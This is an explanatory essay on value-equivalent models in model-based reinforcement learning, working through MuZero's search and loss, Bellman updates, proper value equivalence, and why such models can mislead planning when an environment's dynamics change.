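# Value-equivalent models and what failure under changed dynamics shows about planning

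## Learned models, planning and tests that change the environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some agents also learn a model, a predictor of what follows each action, and use it to look ahead before acting. The best-known example is MuZero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2019. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on a suite of 57 Atari video games. Its model is unusual because it is trained to predict only rewards, values and good moves. Anything else, including what will appear on the board or screen, can be wrong or missing from the model.

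Suppose researchers train an agent to walk in a physics simulator, then increase the gravity, and the agent falls over when it tries to walk again. Perhaps it never planned and had only learned which movement to make in each posture, and those movements no longer work. Or perhaps it planned as before, using a model in which gravity still had its old strength. The fall would look the same in either case. Telling the two apart depends on what "planning" and "model" mean, and defining those words requires a little standard mathematics.

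### States, values and the Bellman operator

Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$ (such as the pieces on a board, or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints) and the agent picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$ and gives the agent a reward, a single number with expected value $r(s,a)$. The rules in $p$ are the environment's dynamics, which include gravity in the walking task and the way a knight moves in chess.

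A policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the probability of choosing each action. To compare policies one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, handles this by shrinking a reward once for every step of delay. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\, R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

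Here $R_1$ is the reward for the first action, $R_2$ the reward for the second, and so on.

The Bellman operator is a way to compute this sum one step at a time. It takes any guess $v$ about the values and returns an updated guess, made of the expected immediate reward plus the discounted old guess at the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it as an expectation, which for a finite number of states and actions works out as

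$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \,\right]$$

Whatever the first guess, repeated application converges to $v_\pi$.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a fork. If it turns left, it reaches a bridge, and one more step takes it across to the depot, where it earns 10. If it turns right, the road to the same depot and reward takes one step more than the bridge. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let the initial estimate of every state's value be 0. For the policy of turning left, the first application of the operator raises the value of the bridge to 10 and leaves the fork at 0. The second raises the fork to $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and further applications change nothing. For the policy of turning right, the fork settles at 8.1, so turning left is better.

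### Stored policies and planning

The robot could act well at the fork without doing this arithmetic when it gets there. It could look up the entry "fork: left" in a table learned over many deliveries. It would then be a stored-policy agent, which maps situations to actions learned earlier and computes no consequences when it acts. A neural network that turns a camera image into a motor command in a single pass does the same on a larger scale. An agent that stores a number for each action and picks the action with the largest number is also a stored-policy agent, because the numbers summarize past experience and the agent doesn't predict where the action leads.

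Planning means using a model to predict the consequences of several actions, comparing them and choosing one. In reinforcement learning, the word also covers any computation that uses a model to improve a policy. In that wider sense, a robot could plan overnight, store the resulting policy and follow it while driving the next morning. Under the narrower definition, the robot is a stored-policy agent while it drives. That classification seems right for explaining behaviour, because once the robot has stopped consulting its model, correcting the model cannot change where it turns next.

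Suppose the bridge collapses, so that a robot that drives onto it earns nothing and the run ends. The stored-policy robot, which computes no values, still turns left and goes into the river. A planning robot whose model includes the collapse computes 0 for left and 8.1 for right, so it turns right. But a planning robot whose model still has the bridge standing computes 9 for left and 8.1 for right, as before, so it also turns left and goes into the river.

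Kool (2018) describes the advantage of a model in similar terms. When something blocks a route, an agent with a model only has to change that part of the model, and all the values it computes from the model then reflect the change. An agent with stored values has to relearn them through experience. However, the first agent has to correct its model before it can benefit, and sometimes its input contains no information about what changed. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) gives an example from MuJoCo, a common physics simulator, where in many tasks the agent observes only the positions and velocities of a robot's joints. A change in gravity alters accelerations, which a velocity at a single moment does not reveal, so a policy that maps one observation to one action cannot be optimal under both low and high gravity. A planner restricted to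 the same single observation would have the same problem, because its model would have to make the same prediction in both cases.

So a model can be out of date, and it can also leave things out by design. A faithful model is one whose predicted transitions match the environment's, whether or not they matter for reward. A faithful model of the robot's world would include the ripples on the river, which make no difference to any delivery. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, an account for general readers, defend leaving such things out by arguing that it is more useful to know that an umbrella will keep you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops. Grimm and colleagues formalized this idea as the value-equivalent model, which yields the same Bellman updates as the environment for a stated set of policies and functions but may otherwise differ from it. They say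 the principle explains the success of several systems, including MuZero.

### One decision by MuZero

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, searched a tree of possible moves using a simulator programmed with the rules of the game. The simulator supplied the position after each move, the legal moves in that position, and whether the game was over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside the search with a learned neural network. MuZero still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for positions deeper in the tree, and its search can continue past the end of a game. The designers rely on training to handle both cases. The network quickly learns to give little probability to moves that never occur, and it learns to keep predicting the same value once a game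 has ended.

The network has three parts. The representation function $h$ encodes recent observations as a latent state, a vector of numbers:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \ldots, o_t)$$

For Go the input covers the last eight board positions, and for Atari the last 32 screen images together with the 32 actions that led to them. (A history that long could in principle show that objects have begun to fall faster. Whether the network makes anything of it is another matter, since training under a single gravity gives it no error to learn from.)

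The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a hypothetical action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state:

$$r^k,\, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

The superscripts count imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the latent state after three actions that the agent has not taken. The prediction function $f$ then reads two things off each latent state:

$$\mathbf{p}^k,\, v^k = f(s^k)$$

$v^k$ is a value estimate and $\mathbf{p}^k$ is a set of probabilities over actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) calls these probabilities the policy prior, to distinguish them from the behaviour policy, meaning the actions MuZero picks after searching. Training adjusts all three parts together so that their predictions match the rewards received, the estimated returns and the results of earlier searches. It does not require the latent states to resemble the real ones.

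MuZero uses these parts to run a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of predicted futures from $s^0$, one simulation at a time. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per search in the board games and 50 in Atari. The method's name is partly a holdover from traditional versions, which evaluated a position by playing it out with random moves. MuZero uses the value estimate $v$ instead.

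For every action $a$ from every latent state $s$ in the tree, the program keeps a visit count $N(s,a)$, an average value $Q(s,a)$ and the prior probability $P(s,a)$, along with the predicted reward and next latent state. Each simulation starts at the root and follows, at every latent state it comes to, the action with the highest score. If $n$ is the number of visits to all actions from $s$ together, the score of action $a$ is

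$$Q(s,a) + c(n)\, \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + N(s,a)}\, P(s,a), \qquad c(n) = 1.25 + \log\left( 1 + \frac{n+1}{19652} \right)$$

The first term favours actions that have turned out well so far in the search. Atari scores have no fixed upper limit, so the program rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values found so far in the tree. The second term favours actions with a high prior and shrinks as an action gets more visits. The factor $c(n)$ is nearly constant, rising from 1.25 to only about 1.29 after 800 visits.

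The prior matters quite a lot when simulations are few. Suppose that, in an Atari search of 50 simulations, an action has a prior of 1 percent and its value counts as 0 until the search tries it. Even just before the last simulation, after 49 visits to other actions, its score is only $0.01 \times 7 \times 1.25$, or about 0.09. If any other action keeps a rescaled average above that, the search never tries the unlikely action, however good it might have been.

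When a simulation arrives at an action it has not yet tried, the program calls the dynamics function once and the prediction function once, and adds the new latent state to the tree. It then passes the result back up the path. For a path of $l$ steps, it sets the estimate $G$ at the far end to the predicted value there and works towards the root one step at a time:

$$G^l = v^l, \qquad G^k = r^{k+1} + \gamma\, G^{k+1}$$

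Each $G^k$ is therefore the sum of the discounted predicted rewards along the rest of the path and the discounted value at its end. With one step remaining, this is $r + \gamma v$, the quantity inside the Bellman operator, but with the learned model replacing the environment's dynamics. The program updates the averages $Q$ along the path with these estimates, adds one to each count, and starts the next simulation.

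After the last simulation MuZero draws its action at random, with each action's probability proportional to a power of its visit count at the root:

$$\Pr(a) \propto N(s^0,a)^{1/T}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strictly MuZero follows the visit counts when it chooses an action. If one action has 40 visits and the only other action has 10, MuZero picks the first with probability 0.8 at $T = 1$ and above 0.99 at $T = 0.25$, the lowest setting in its Atari training. The environment then returns a new observation, and MuZero repeats the procedure from there.

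MuZero's search is planning by the definition above, because it computes predicted rewards and values for different actions and compares them. It does this on every move because the programmers wrote it into the code. With most trained networks, researchers would have to infer planning from behaviour or from studying the network's internals. They can tell that MuZero plans by reading its code, before running any test, which makes it a useful check on behavioural tests of planning.

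Planning improves MuZero's play much more in Go than in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that a fully trained MuZero gained more than 1000 Elo points, a measure of playing strength, in Go when they raised its search time from a tenth of a second per move to 50 seconds. In Atari the gains were slight and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played well there even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy prior alone, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the prior has learned most of what the search would add. With one simulation, MuZero is effectively a stored-policy agent. The full program therefore contains both a planner and a stored policy, and how much each contributes to a given action depends on the game and the number of simulations.

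A dynamics-change test alters an environment's dynamics after training and checks whether the agent's behaviour adapts. This seems a natural test of planning because a stored policy changes only through new experience of the affected states, while a planner can use one corrected prediction in every decision that depends on it. Neuroscientists use related tests to distinguish these two kinds of behaviour in rodents and humans, as *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) notes, and *The LoCA Regret* (2020) brought the approach to artificial agents.

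## Value equivalence: how much of the true dynamics a model may ignore

Correcting a prediction can help a planner only if its model makes that prediction, and a model like MuZero's may leave out a great deal. Over the past decade, researchers have worked out fairly precisely how much a model can omit or get wrong before planning suffers.

### Fitting a model to the decision

Researchers usually fit a model without considering how an agent will use it. They record transitions, each a state, an action and the state that followed, and choose the model that makes those transitions most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. This penalizes every error in predicting the next state, including errors that don't affect any reward. For example, if a robot's camera can see a river, its model would need to predict the ripples well even if they are irrelevant to the robot's task.

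Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, called this "an overkill". They proposed value-aware model learning, the precursor of value equivalence, which scores a model by its errors about the value of the next state. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, restates their loss, which for a finite number of states is

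$$\ell(\tilde p) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\, \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \left| \sum_{s'} \big( p(s'|s,a) - \tilde p(s'|s,a) \big)\, v(s') \right|^2 \right]$$

$\tilde p$ stands for the model's transition probabilities and $p$ for the true ones. The expectation runs over the state-action pairs in the data, and for each pair the maximum picks the function in $\mathcal{V}$ on which the model does worst. The loss has to cover the worst case because the true value function is still unknown when the model is trained. All that is known is that the planner will draw its estimates from $\mathcal{V}$.

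How much a model may ignore depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. Farahmand gives the extreme example of a $\mathcal{V}$ that contains only constant functions. If every state has the same value, it makes no difference where an action leads, so every model has zero loss, however wrong it is. At the other extreme, $\mathcal{V}$ could contain every function that changes no faster than the distance between states. The worst-case error for a given state and action is then the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the model's prediction into the true distribution. That distance is zero only if the prediction is exactly right. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that fitting a model this way is useful for planning when the distance between states reflects how similar they are for control.

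A nearly perfect maximum-likelihood model also has a small value-aware loss, because small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in an average of bounded values. The two methods lead to different models when no available model is nearly perfect and reducing some errors means accepting others.

The worst case is hard to compute for most sets of functions, so Farahmand's 2018 method drops it. The learner fits a model that is accurate for the planner's current value estimate, updates the estimate with that model, and repeats. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) states that a model with zero loss can replace the environment in computing the Bellman operator. Value equivalence is defined by that property.

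### Equal Bellman updates

Let $\Pi$ be a set of policies and $\mathcal{V}$ a set of functions that assign a number to each state. Under the 2020 definition by Grimm and colleagues, a model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

$\mathcal{T}_\pi$ is the Bellman operator of the real environment, and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ is the same operator with the model's rewards and transition probabilities in place of the real ones. If the model has the rewards right, the condition reduces to one equation for each state, policy and function:

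$$\sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} \big( \tilde p(s'|s,a) - p(s'|s,a) \big)\, v(s') = 0$$

A value-equivalent model only has to get the expected value of the next state right, so its errors can cancel. Suppose one of the delivery robot's actions always takes it to a warehouse. Let $v$ be 10 at the depot, 5 at the warehouse and 0 in the river. A model that predicts the depot or the river with equal probability gives the correct expected value of 5. It is value equivalent for $v$, although it never predicts the warehouse.

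If $\mathcal{V}$ also contains a second function, with 8 at the warehouse and the other two values unchanged, the model no longer qualifies, because the true expectation is 8 and the model still gives 5. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be a model's probabilities for depot, warehouse and river after this action. To match both expectations, they must satisfy $10x + 5y = 5$ and $10x + 8y = 8$. The only solution is $x = 0$, $y = 1$, so only a model that predicts this action correctly qualifies.

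Errors can cancel across actions too. Suppose $\Pi$ contains only the policy of turning left or right at the fork with equal probability. A model that swaps the two turns gives the same average, so it passes, but a robot that used it to choose a turn would choose the wrong one. Adding the policy "always turn left" to $\Pi$ rules this model out.

Adding a policy or function to the sets adds equations and removes none, so the class of value-equivalent models can only shrink or stay the same. The true model satisfies every equation, so it is always in the class if the learner can represent it. If the sets include all policies and all functions, no other model is left. This is because the sets then include, for each state, the function that is 1 at that state and 0 everywhere else. The expected value of this function after an action is the probability of landing in that state, so a model that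 gives the correct expected value for all such functions also gives the correct probability for every transition.

Adding more functions or policies to the set a model must handle doesn't always constrain the model further. If its rewards are right and it gives correct updates for two functions, it also gives correct updates for any weighted sum of them. Similarly, a model that gives correct updates for every policy that always takes the same action ("always go left", "always go right") gives correct updates for all policies. Many agents can represent a value function only as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, so for them a model that gives correct updates for those features is as good as a perfect one.

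### Counting the models that remain

Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast the class shrinks. Write $|S|$ for the number of states and $|A|$ for the number of actions, and assume the rewards are known. A model then has $|S||A|$ rows of transition probabilities. Each row has $|S|$ entries that must add up to 1, which leaves $|S| - 1$ of them free, so an unrestricted model has $(|S|-1)|S||A|$ free numbers. Take $m$ policies whose action probabilities are linearly independent in every state (none is a weighted sum of the others) and $k$ linearly independent functions. The number of dimensions left to the value-equivalent models is at most

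$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

The bound depends on the number of policies multiplied by the number of functions because each function constrains the model under $m$ independent mixtures of actions, one for each policy. Adding a function therefore lowers the bound by $m|S|$.

With three states and two actions, an unrestricted model has 12 free numbers. The bound is rather loose here because it ignores the requirement that each row add up to 1. Including that requirement gives $|S|\,(|A|(|S|-1) - mk)$, as long as no weighted sum of the functions is constant. The table gives both counts for the three-state case.

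| Policies $m$ | Functions $k$ | Published bound | Count with rows adding up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The published bound reaches zero, leaving only the true model, when $m = |A|$ and $k = |S|$. The tighter count reaches zero with one function fewer, which is why two functions were enough to identify the true model in the warehouse example. With a single policy, the count never reaches zero, whichever functions are used, because one policy doesn't separate the effects of the two actions.

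In realistic problems, the class of value-equivalent models is still very large after a few value functions have been imposed. A transition model of a maze with 68 squares and four actions has 18,224 free parameters, and requiring it to be right about one value function for all four actions removes only 272 of them. If a model only has to be right about a handful of value functions, the learner has plenty of freedom to choose one that is easy to store or learn.

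### Models too small to be right about everything

That freedom matters most when the learner cannot represent the true dynamics at all. Grimm and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state environment. Every arrival in state 1 earns a reward of 1, and every action in states 2 and 3 leads back to state 1, so only the choice in state 1 matters. There, action $a$ leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and action $b$ with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Action $a$ is better because it is more likely to stay in state 1, which earns the most reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return from state 1 is about 7.1 for always choosing $a$ and about 6.1 for always choosing $b$.

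Suppose the learner can only represent models that give states 1 and 3 equal probability. The maximum-likelihood model gets the probability of state 2 exactly right and splits the rest evenly:

| | Action $a$: states 1, 2, 3 | Action $b$: states 1, 2, 3 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $b$ |
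| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ |

The value-equivalence model is chosen to minimize the error in the Bellman updates for a single function, which equals 1 at state 1 and 0 elsewhere. No model in the allowed family gets those updates exactly right, but the closest one still ranks the actions correctly. However, it describes the environment very poorly. After action $a$, it assigns zero probability to state 2, which follows 40 percent of the time, and probability 0.5 to state 3, which never follows. No model could have a lower likelihood, because this one rules out a transition that happens regularly.

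The same paper compares the two methods in three larger environments. In "four rooms" an agent walks through a maze of 68 squares to a rewarded corner, and a tenth of its moves go in a random direction. In "catch" it slides a paddle under a falling ball, with 250 possible states. In "cart-pole" it pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, and the state is five continuous numbers. In each case the experimenters gathered a million transitions from random actions, trained models of limited capacity by both methods, computed a policy from each model, and tested the policy in the real environment.

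For the maze and the ball game, they limited capacity by capping the rank of the matrix of transition probabilities. In effect, this forces every prediction through a small number of intermediate categories, so many states share their predictions. For cart-pole, the models were neural networks with a similar cap on their layers, and the conventional model was trained to minimize the squared error of its next-state predictions.

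The value-equivalence models generally led to better policies, with the largest advantage in four rooms and catch when capacity was tightest. Part of the comparison is a little unfair, because in one set of experiments $\mathcal{V}$ consisted of the true value functions of randomly generated policies. A learning agent wouldn't have these, so the value-equivalence models had information that the others lacked. In the other experiments, $\mathcal{V}$ came from the functions the agent could represent, either clusters of nearby states or randomly generated neural networks, and value equivalence still did better. These environments are small, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that the practical importance of the difference depends on the task. It also reports the claim from this line of research that the gap widens as observations get larger, which is plausible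 for camera images, where most of the detail has nothing to do with reward.

### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition has an awkward feature. As the sets of policies and functions grow, the model has to describe more and more of the environment, until it has to include the ripples on the river after all. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, looked for a condition that remains loose. They began by comparing the results of $k$ Bellman updates in a row instead of one:

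$$\mathcal{M}^k(\Pi, \mathcal{V}) = \{\, \tilde m : \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^k v = \mathcal{T}_\pi^k v \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi,\ v \in \mathcal{V} \,\}$$

This is the order-$k$ class, and the 2020 definition is the case $k = 1$. At higher orders the model may be wrong at the intermediate steps.

A small version of an example from the 2021 paper shows how wrong a model can be and still belong to the order-2 class. A robot shuttles between a depot and a warehouse, with no other option. It earns 1 each time it leaves the depot and nothing on the way back. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two updates of any guess $v$ give $1 + 0.81\,v(\text{depot})$ at the depot and $0.9 + 0.81\,v(\text{warehouse})$ at the warehouse. Now suppose that in the model the robot never moves, and earns about 0.526 per step at the depot or 0.474 at the warehouse. Two updates at the depot give $0.526 + 0.9 \times 0.526 \approx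 1$ plus $0.81\,v(\text{depot})$, which matches the true result, and the warehouse result also matches. The motionless model therefore belongs to the order-2 class for every function $v$. It fails at order 1 because the true update at the depot depends on the value of the warehouse, while the model's update does not.

A model that matches the environment after two Bellman updates also matches it after four or six, because that repeats the same two updates, but it may not match after three. In general, the order-$k$ class lies inside the order-$K$ class whenever $k$ divides $K$, provided that Bellman updates map $\mathcal{V}$ into itself.

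As $k$ grows, discounting wipes out the influence of the initial guess, and what is left is the value function of the policy. The limit is proper value equivalence:

$$\mathcal{M}^\infty(\Pi) = \{\, \tilde m : \tilde v_\pi = v_\pi \ \text{ for all } \pi \in \Pi \,\}$$

A model is proper value equivalent with respect to $\Pi$ if it gives every policy in $\Pi$ its correct value function. This definition no longer uses the set $\mathcal{V}$, so one has to choose only the policies. The shuttle example has only one policy, so the motionless model is proper value equivalent with respect to all policies, even though all its transitions are false.

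Grimm and colleagues also found a way to check the condition without computing infinitely many updates. A model is proper value equivalent for $\pi$ exactly when a single update with the model leaves the true value function unchanged:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s) \left[ \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde p(s'|s,a)\, v_\pi(s') \right] = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{in every state } s$$

This makes it possible to use the condition as a training loss, and they argue that MuZero's loss approximately bounds one of this kind.

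A value-equivalent model can get irrelevant details wrong. Suppose each state consists of a part $x$ that affects reward and a background $y$ that doesn't, and the values of all policies in $\Pi$ depend only on $x$. Then a model can make the background always jump to some fixed pattern, whatever it was before, and still give the right values. Each possible pattern gives a different such model. Order-1 equivalence for all functions would exclude these models, because some functions depend on the background. *Minimal Value-Equivalent Partial Models for Scalable and Robust Planning* (2023) goes further, with models that cover only the relevant features, and notes that planning with them loses no value in the true environment.

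According to the 2021 paper, the proper class generally contains many models even when $\Pi$ includes every policy. The number depends on the environment. Each policy adds its own equations, and where the choice of action matters in every state, the value functions differ in so many ways that exact equality leaves little or no room for a model to differ from the true dynamics. Trained models never reach exact equality, though, and allowing a small error admits many more models.

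### Why the guarantee needs every deterministic policy

If a model is proper value equivalent with respect to all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. Suppose instead that the model's optimal policy were worse than the truly optimal one in some state of the real environment. The model gives both policies their correct values, so the truly optimal policy would also be better in the model, which contradicts the assumption that the other policy is optimal there.

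The argument compares only two policies, and we can always choose deterministic ones, which take a single action in each state. It is therefore enough for $\Pi$ to contain every deterministic policy. This weaker requirement can admit more models. Grimm and colleagues give a three-state example in which a model and an environment agree on every deterministic policy but disagree on one that chooses actions at random, because random choice lets the agent go back and forth in ways that no fixed choice allows.

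Leaving out even one deterministic policy can break the guarantee, because the missing policy might be the only optimal one. Suppose $\Pi$ contains "turn right" but not "turn left" at the robot's fork. A model in which the bridge doesn't exist gives turning right its correct value of 8.1, so it is proper value equivalent for $\Pi$. But it gives turning left a value of 0, so a robot that plans with it turns right and misses the better route, worth 9. The planning is sound, but the model can be wrong about turning left because that policy is outside $\Pi$.

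No practical training run comes close to meeting the full requirement. A maze with 104 squares and four actions has $4^{104}$ deterministic policies, or about $4 \times 10^{62}$. Training covers only a tiny sample of these, and the resulting model is only approximately right even for that sample.

Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, worked out what approximation costs. If a model's value for every policy is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, its best policy falls short of the optimum by at most $2\epsilon$. The model can undervalue the truly optimal policy by $\epsilon$ and overvalue its own favourite by $\epsilon$, and no larger gap can escape notice. Errors in single Bellman updates are more dangerous because they accumulate. If each update of the true value functions is off by at most $\epsilon$, the guaranteed limit on the loss becomes $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$,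 or $200\epsilon$ at a discount factor of 0.99. If the learner has only estimates of those value functions, each within $\delta$ of the truth, the limit rises to

$$\frac{2(\epsilon + 2\gamma\delta)}{1-\gamma}$$

These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. But the bounds suggest a trade-off for small models. Adding functions to the set brings it closer to covering the true value functions, but a small model then fits each one less well. The 2022 paper tested this in four rooms with 1 to 19 randomly generated functions and various limits on the model's rank. Some of the smallest models planned better when they had fewer functions to fit.

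### A maze with impossible moves

The 2021 paper shows what a model with the right values and the wrong dynamics can look like. The environment is a version of four rooms with 104 squares. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right, and no action moves it diagonally. It moves as intended 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise, and it stays put if it runs into a wall. Entering the top right square earns a reward of 1.

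The experimenters started from 120 random models for each order of equivalence (1, 30, 40, 50, 60 and the infinite limit) and trained each model for 500,000 steps. They drew the policies from a pool of 100,000, some deterministic and some random. As the order increased, the trained models ended up further apart, and the region of models that planned optimally grew. The extra freedom helped when model capacity was limited: in a separate experiment that restricted the models' rank, models trained only on deterministic policies led to better plans than models trained on both kinds, and the difference appeared as the limit tightened.

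They then picked one proper value-equivalent model at random and ran the environment's optimal policy in it 5,000 times, for 30 steps each, from a bottom corner of the maze. Many of the resulting paths cut diagonally across the grid, whereas paths in the real maze follow it. Grimm and colleagues point out that these differences have to "balance out", since the model gives any policy the same value as the environment does.

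A simplified case shows how that can happen. Suppose moves always succeed, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the agent's policy heads for the goal. The agent's square has a value of 0.81, the next square on its path 0.9, and the square after that, which is diagonal to the first, 1. The true move leads to the next square, so the value of the agent's square is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. In the false model, the agent jumps straight to the diagonal square with probability 0.474 and stays where it is with probability 0.526. The average value of where it ends up is $0.474 \times 1 + 0.526 \times 0.81 = 0.9$, the same as the value of the square it should have reached. The agent sometimes gains a step and sometimes loses one, and the two errors cancel. False rewards can also make a false model produce the right values, as they did for the robot that never moved.

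For a whole set of policies, the same probabilities have to balance under every policy's values at once, which is much harder. The maze model came from a finite training run on a sample of policies, so its values match the true ones only approximately. Some of its diagonal moves may have remained because they barely affect any value and so had little effect on the training loss. The model is good enough for planning in this maze, but it is not a reliable guide to the maze's layout, because a model can support good decisions while getting the simplest facts about movement wrong.

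### Equivalent to one environment only

Both definitions compare a model with one environment. The 2020 definition uses the true Bellman operator and the 2021 definition uses the true value functions, both of which depend on the dynamics $p$. If the dynamics change after training, the true values may change while the model stays the same. Proper value equivalence still holds if the change doesn't affect the value of any policy in $\Pi$, as with a new pattern of ripples. But if the value of even one policy in $\Pi$ changes, the model is no longer equivalent for that policy, and the proof that the model's best policy is optimal no longer applies.

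When the dynamics change, a faithful model also becomes inaccurate, but only about the transitions that changed, and correcting those makes it faithful again. A value-equivalent model may need more correction. Its false transitions were harmless because their errors cancelled out under the old values, and under new values they may no longer cancel out, even in parts of the environment where the dynamics are the same.

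## What MuZero's training requires of its model

Schrittwieser and colleagues used the phrase "value equivalence" in 2019, a year before Grimm and colleagues defined it, for models in which the total reward along a path matches the total in the real environment. MuZero's loss, the error that training reduces, contains neither the Bellman operator nor the stated set of policies found in Grimm and colleagues' definition, so it isn't obvious which models have a low loss or how much they can get wrong.

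### The loss, term by term

Each training example is a stretch of recorded play. The program encodes the observations up to some time $t$, then applies the dynamics function $K$ times, using the actions that the agent really took next. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $K$ to 5. This produces the latent states $s_t^0, \ldots, s_t^K$, and at each of them the program compares the network's predictions with targets from the recording:

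$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, L^{\text{reward}}_k + L^{\text{value}}_k + L^{\text{policy}}_k \,\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

$\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, and the last term keeps them small. The reward term measures the gap between the predicted reward $r_t^k$ and $u_{t+k}$, the reward the agent received. The policy term does the same for the predicted probabilities $\mathbf{p}_t^k$ and $\pi_{t+k}$, the share of visits that each action got in the search at time $t+k$, so the network learns to guess the result of a search. The value term sets the predicted value $v_t^k$ against a target $z_{t+k}$, which in board games is the final result ($-1$, 0 or 1). In Atari it adds up the next $n$ rewards and uses the search's own value estimate $\nu$ for everything after them:

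$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

Suppose the delivery robot turned left at the fork and crossed the bridge. After the first action, the targets are a reward of 0, a value of 10 and a policy of driving on. After the second, they are a reward of 10 and a value of 0. The latent state between the two actions can be anything from which the network predicts the right value and policy, and then the reward of 10 for the second action. It could even be the same latent state that the network uses for a robot in a tunnel.

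One step later, the program could check this prediction by encoding the new observation, which gives a second latent state for the same moment, $s_{t+1}^0$. No term in the loss compares it with the predicted $s_t^1$. The two states share the same value and policy targets, so the value and policy predictions made from them should agree, but the vectors themselves can be completely different. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this freedom. They write that "the agent can invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate.

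The policy term has no counterpart in either definition of value equivalence. Two situations can have the same value but different best moves, and this term penalizes a model that doesn't distinguish them. The term adds a constraint about which moves are good, but it still doesn't require the model to predict what the agent will see.

### How the loss bounds proper value equivalence

In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues connected this loss to proper value equivalence. They first simplified it, using squared errors throughout, dropping the policy term and treating the search's value estimate as equal to the network's. What remains is

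$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[ (z_{t+k} - v_t^k)^2 + (u_{t+k} - r_t^k)^2 \Big]$$

Let $\pi$ now be the policy by which the agent acts, and $d_\pi$ the frequencies with which it visits each state. They show that, for some constant $C$,

$$\big\| v_\pi - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^K v_\pi \big\|_{d_\pi}^2 \;\le\; C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[\ell_t]$$

The left side measures how much $K$ Bellman updates with the model change the true value function, as a mean squared error weighted by the visit frequencies. If the updates leave the function unchanged in every state, the model is proper value equivalent for $\pi$, as with the single update described earlier.

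The proof has three steps:

1. Recorded rewards and returns are noisy, but an average of squared errors is never smaller than the square of the average error. The expected loss is therefore at least as large as the squared gaps between what the environment and the model give on average.
2. Among the value terms, the proof keeps only the first ($k=0$) and the last ($k=K$). The first measures how far the network's value function $v$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation for $\pi$, and hence how far it can be from $v_\pi$. The last measures the model's error about the value $K$ steps ahead.
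3. The result of $K$ updates with the model consists of the predicted rewards along the way and the discounted value at the end. Its error cannot exceed the combined errors in the rewards, in the final value and in $v$ itself, suitably weighted, and the loss contains all of these.

The third step needs an assumption about smoothness. For some fixed number $g$, the largest error of $v$ in any state must be less than $g$ times its root-mean-square error over the states the agent visits. Grimm and colleagues call this assumption modest, which seems right for states the agent visits often but less so for the others. If $v$ is wrong in only one state, which the agent visits once in a million steps, the root-mean-square error is a thousandth of the error there, so $g$ has to be over 1,000. If the agent never visits that state, no value of $g$ is large enough.

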